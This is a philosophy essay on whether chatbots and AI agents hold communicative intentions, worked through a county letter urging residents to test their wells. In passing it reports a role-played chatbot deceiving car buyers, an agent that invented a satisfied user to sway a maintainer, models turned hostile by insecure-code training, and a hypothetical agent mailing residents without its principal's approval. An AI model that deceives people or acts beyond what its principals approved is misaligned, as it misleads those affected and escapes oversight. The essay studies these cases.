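A chatbot might not need a complete communicative intention if it writes on behalf of someone else. A spokeswoman can announce that the city council approves money for a bus station even if she voted against it. This is a proxy speech act, in which one party speaks for another, who is answerable for what is said. Philip Nickel argued in 2013 that language-generating machines perform such acts for the engineers who designed them, and that people and organisations bear the ultimate responsibility.

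Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, develop this view using a letter from Missouri's tax department telling someone they still owe $198. The clerk who wrote it had some objective, but probably not the layered intentions Grice describes. Green and Michel think the clerk still asserts, warns and requests on the state's behalf. The state authorised the clerk to speak for it, and the clerk stays within what the state has already committed itself to, such as its tax rates.

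Green and Michel then replace the clerk with two imaginary machines. The first, Traffic I, detects speeding cars and automatically posts fines. Its letters convey that a driver owes 50 euros, but they doubt that Traffic I asserts this, because it lacks the mental representations needed to have objectives. The second, RobotCop, patrols a motorway, questions drivers and chooses between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. Green and Michel think that RobotCop does have objectives and performs speech acts for the police, even if it doesn't want drivers to recognise those objectives.

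By this standard, the chatbot could tell residents things on the county's behalf even if it lacked part of what Grice requires, though it would still need objectives. The proxy view works less well where nobody foresaw the content. "The county pays for it" is within the county's commitments if the county has a policy of paying, but perhaps nobody there had ever taken a position on how long a test lasts. Persuasive writing also differs from a tax demand, which follows from a rate and an income, because the writer has to choose which facts to mention.

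We could say that the official authorised the chatbot to make any true and relevant statement in favour of testing, much as a minister authorises a press officer. This would explain why the county is responsible for the sentence about the ten minutes, but not why it is in the letter. If the chatbot had invented the free test, it would have exceeded even this broad authority.

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that treating chatbots as proxies does not settle who is responsible for what they write. Philosophers already discuss whether anyone is properly responsible when a self-driving car hurts somebody. Löhr thinks speech raises a different problem, because assertions, promises and orders always create commitments between particular people. If a friend tells you that a bridge is open, you can ask her how she knows. If a third party offered to pay for your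 detour, you still wouldn't have her reasons. In Löhr's view, responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so either chatbots don't speak and we are fundamentally mistaken about their output, or we need a broader concept of responsibility.

This objection is stronger for private conversations than for the well letter. A resident who doubts the sentence about arsenic can call the county, and the official can check the evidence and stand by the claim, as a new manager can defend a predecessor's report. But when the chatbot tells the official that arsenic has no taste, the developer has not committed to defending that particular sentence. Holding the chatbot responsible doesn't help much either if Butlin and Viebahn are right that it has no interests a sanction could harm.

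### What the designers intended

Samuel Wheeler argues in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* that a chatbot's sentences get their meaning from its designers' intentions. He imagines that he and his son, also called Samuel, share an email account and both receive messages from their bank headed "Message for SAMUEL". Nobody at the bank has either man in mind, but each message refers to only one of them. The customer meant himself when he filled in the bank's form, and the bank's staff and programmers set up a system that would use the name he gave. Wheeler regards this as an intention that the bank and its customers share.

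He makes a similar point about his thermostat, which can display a true temperature without having intentions because people designed it to do so. He borrows Ruth Millikan's term "proper function" for what a thing is supposed to do, and says a chatbot's proper function is to produce true sentences relevant to a query. On this view, if an exact duplicate of the network came into being by accident, with no designers and no training on human writing, its sentences would not be true or false.

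Even if Wheeler is right about meaning, he has not identified anyone who intended to tell the residents about the ten minutes. The bank decided what its message would offer and left a gap for the customer's name, but the chatbot's developers decided none of the letter's content. They may have wanted it to be accurate, but they had no aim that they meant these residents to recognise.

Training can also produce behaviour that its designers never intended. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses experiments in which models trained to write insecure code went on to express wishes to harm people. When researchers explicitly asked for insecure code during the same training, the models did not become hostile. Marks and colleagues think the training examples serve as evidence about the kind of character the network should portray. Writing insecure code unasked suggests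 a malicious character, whereas writing it on request suggests an obedient one. If so, the designers' intentions affect the letter only through a character that may differ from the one they wanted.

### Make-believe with real readers

Perhaps nobody meant the sentence about the ten minutes, and we only pretend that someone did. Mallory defends a view like this using ELIZA's best-known role, a psychotherapist called DOCTOR. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the program, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it. He concluded that even a simple program could cause delusional thinking in normal people. Mallory suggests that she was more like someone who cries at the theatre, and that ELIZA's output was a prop that led her to imagine DOCTOR asking her questions.

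People can learn real facts from make-believe. For example, we can find an Italian town by imagining Italy as a boot and looking at the arch. Mallory thinks we use pocket calculators in the same way, by treating the marks on the screen as an answer. In *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, Krueger and Roberts (2024) also understand our encounters with AI as make-believe, in which people even imagine what the artificial agent does when they are not looking at it.

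The official might be playing a game like this by asking an imaginary assistant for a letter and posting the result. The residents aren't, because they believe the county is writing to them. Mallory accepts that some people do make this kind of mistake, such as someone who argues with a bot on Twitter. But a resident's mistake about who wrote to her doesn't explain how the ten minutes got into the letter. If the chatbot chose them to bring in bookings, it still made that choice even if we call the speaker fictional.

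In a 2023 paper, Shanahan and colleagues attributed the pretence to the model, comparing a chatbot to an actor in an improvised play. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* explains that they think the model keeps a range of possible characters open, which they illustrate with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly chooses an object at the start, but a model may answer every question consistently without having chosen one, and then name different objects if we generate its final answer several times. Asvin G. and Lindsey found evidence that a chat model settles on a topic before it starts writing, which suggests that trained assistants may leave less open than this comparison implies.

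Berger and Dung describe how Shanahan and colleagues applied their view to a chatbot instructed to sell cars for more than they are worth. On this view, the intention to deceive belongs only to the character, even if the network's weights encode the cars' true values. Shanahan and colleagues say that the chatbot's behaviour is "role play all the way down". Yet a customer would lose real money by believing the chatbot. Comparing the chatbot with people who speak or write for a character or for someone else helps to decide whether anyone intended to deceive her.

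An actor who plays a dishonest car dealer on stage cheats nobody, but if he plays the same part at a real dealership and takes a customer's savings, he intentionally cheats her. We can attribute the deception to the actor because he has beliefs and aims apart from his role. If a chatbot has no comparable beliefs or aims behind its character, then when it deceives someone, either the character intended the deception or nobody did.

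When a ghostwriter drafts the well letter and an official reads and signs it, the official, not the ghostwriter, tells residents what it says. But if the ghostwriter included the ten minutes because she expected them to bring in bookings, she has a perlocutionary intention of her own. The intention to tell residents something and the intention to influence them can therefore belong to different people.

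A novel's narrator might beg the "dear reader" to be kinder to horses. If a reader then throws away their whip, the novelist intended this only if she wanted to change how real people treat horses. The narrator's plea is part of the story, and he can't respond to this reader or know that they exist.

A chatbot's character can respond to a user, and Keeling and Street use this to argue that the character has a mind. They begin with two friends, Roberta and Callum, who play a ruthless queen and a bard in Dungeons and Dragons. We can predict much of the game from the queen's desires, but we can predict it at least as well from what the players want and believe. The players' minds also explain what happens when someone breaks character. So Keeling and Street see no reason to count the queen and the bard as two additional minds.

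Keeling and Street think a chatbot has no equivalent of Roberta, the player behind the character. The network is a poor candidate because its behaviour outside its dialogues with users makes little psychological sense. The user doesn't simply imagine the character either, as the castaway Chuck imagines a friend in a volleyball called Wilson in the film *Cast Away*. Users can check their predictions about whether a chatbot will refuse a request, but people guessing at Wilson's moods would have nothing to check their guesses against. Keeling and Street conclude that, if interpretationism is right, the character plausibly has beliefs, desires and intentions.

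They don't argue for interpretationism itself. Their case also concerns the user talking to the character, and the residents took no part in that conversation. The character might intend to satisfy the official while thinking of residents only as a novelist thinks of the people in a story. What matters for the residents is whether anything they do can change what the system writes. If it rewrites its letter when real residents misunderstand it, its aim affects them in the same way whether or not we call it role play. If it only writes what a persuasive county official would write and ignores any response, its intention towards residents is much more like the narrator's.

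That comparison won't always settle the matter. Berger and Dung point out that playing a role can look very much like acting on a real intention, and that role-play theories often don't make clear predictions. For example, a model that plays a conscientious county official may correct misunderstandings because conscientious officials do.

### How stable the character is

Marks and colleagues regard the assistant as a character that the network simulates, and they discuss two views of what might lie behind it. On the first, the network is an alien creature that has its own aims and wears the assistant as a mask, so it would be in the same position as the actor on the forecourt. On the second, the network has no aims and works like an operating system running a simulation, so only the character could have an intention. They leave open whether the character accounts for all of an assistant's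 goal-directed behaviour.

The character is a better candidate if it doesn't change with every remark. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Assistant Axis* on three open models with between 27 and 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal states while it answered normally and while it played up to 275 other roles, such as a reviewer or a ghost. As Maar and colleagues did for rhymes, they used the difference between the average states to define a direction. A reply's position along this direction shows how close the model is to its usual character. Altering the state also changed how a model described itself. When they told one model to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it named the Chinese laboratory that had developed it. After they moved its state away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

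Lu and colleagues tested language models in conversations of up to 15 turns, with other models playing the users. The tested models stayed in their usual character when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. They also drifted after requests to write in a particular authorial voice, which a ghostwriting job may well include.

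The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell along this direction, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that a model's position depends more on the user's latest message than on its previous position. They conclude that training only "loosely tethers" models to the assistant character.

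This research measures how much a model resembles its usual character, which can change without the model's aim changing. For example, a model might become more theatrical and still try to get the wells tested. The users were simulated, and the models were smaller than today's leading ones, which may be steadier. Lu and colleagues also kept models closer to the assistant character by limiting how far their internal states could move. This reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent without harming performance on the tests they used. Developers could therefore make the character a more stable candidate than it is by default.

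Other evidence also suggests that a model's character can be unstable. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* mentions that xAI's chatbot Grok sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" for a brief period. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out that it was, answered "No", and then corrected itself. They suspect that the network was trying to combine incompatible ideas of the assistant. If a character can both accept and deny a sum within one reply, we can't assume that one intention governs every sentence of a letter.

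At most, the assistant seems to carry a manner and some general aims, such as being helpful, from one conversation to another. The specific aim of getting these wells tested comes from the official's request. If the chatbot has an intention towards residents, that intention most plausibly belongs to the assistant as it exists in that conversation.

### Three ways of producing the letter

Suppose first that the official gives the chatbot every point to make in the letter: arsenic has no taste, the test takes ten minutes, the county pays, and people should book before the end of June. The chatbot turns these points into sentences, but the official intends to tell residents these things and urge them to book, just as if a secretary had typed the letter. The chatbot might still have chosen "Dear neighbour" for its effect, but the communicative intention is the official's.

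Suppose the official asks in one line for a letter persuading residents to test their wells, and posts it after a quick look. The official still intends to address the residents and to have the county urge them to book. Arguably, the official also intends to tell them whatever the letter contains, as someone who sends a brochure means to pass on its information. But this general intention doesn't explain why the letter mentions the ten minutes. Lederman and Mahowald similarly think a model can introduce new names without any help from the user's intentions.

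If anything chose to mention the ten minutes in order to influence residents, it was most plausibly the assistant in that conversation, acting as a ghostwriter. That aim would be a perlocutionary intention, but the assistant would still not be the one telling residents anything. If the official reads the second paragraph properly and decides that the ten minutes are a good point, the official also intends to tell residents about them, even though the letter is unchanged. If the assistant had no such aim and the official never read the paragraph, nobody specifically intended to tell residents that the test takes ten minutes.

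Finally, suppose the official asks an agent to get two hundred wells tested by July and gives it access to the county's email and printing service. The agent considers telephone calls and a stall at the market, decides on a letter, and sends it without asking. The official learns of the letter only when a resident calls. The official wanted the wells tested but, not knowing about the letter, had no intention towards its readers. Likewise, a manager who tells her staff to raise sales has not told customers what her staff tell them.

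The agent is now the strongest candidate, if its behaviour supports attributing an intention to it. A real example is the agent that invented a satisfied user to win over a software maintainer. If anyone intended that message to influence the maintainer, the agent did. If an agent had no such intention, the official would not have one just because there was no other candidate.

It's harder to say which part of the agent would have the intention. The agent may work on the mailing through dozens of separate conversations, perhaps with a different network for some of them, and keep its plan in a file that it reads in each one. A single conversation is too short-lived to have the intention, so the best candidate is the continuing system that the plan guides. That system could write to residents as the county or as itself. "We will pay for your test" would be a proxy speech act for the county,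 if the official's instructions or the county's existing policy covered the offer. "I am an AI system working for the county, and I am asking you to book" would address residents in the agent's own name. A resident could then ask the agent why it wanted her to book, but she would still have to send the bill for the test to the county.
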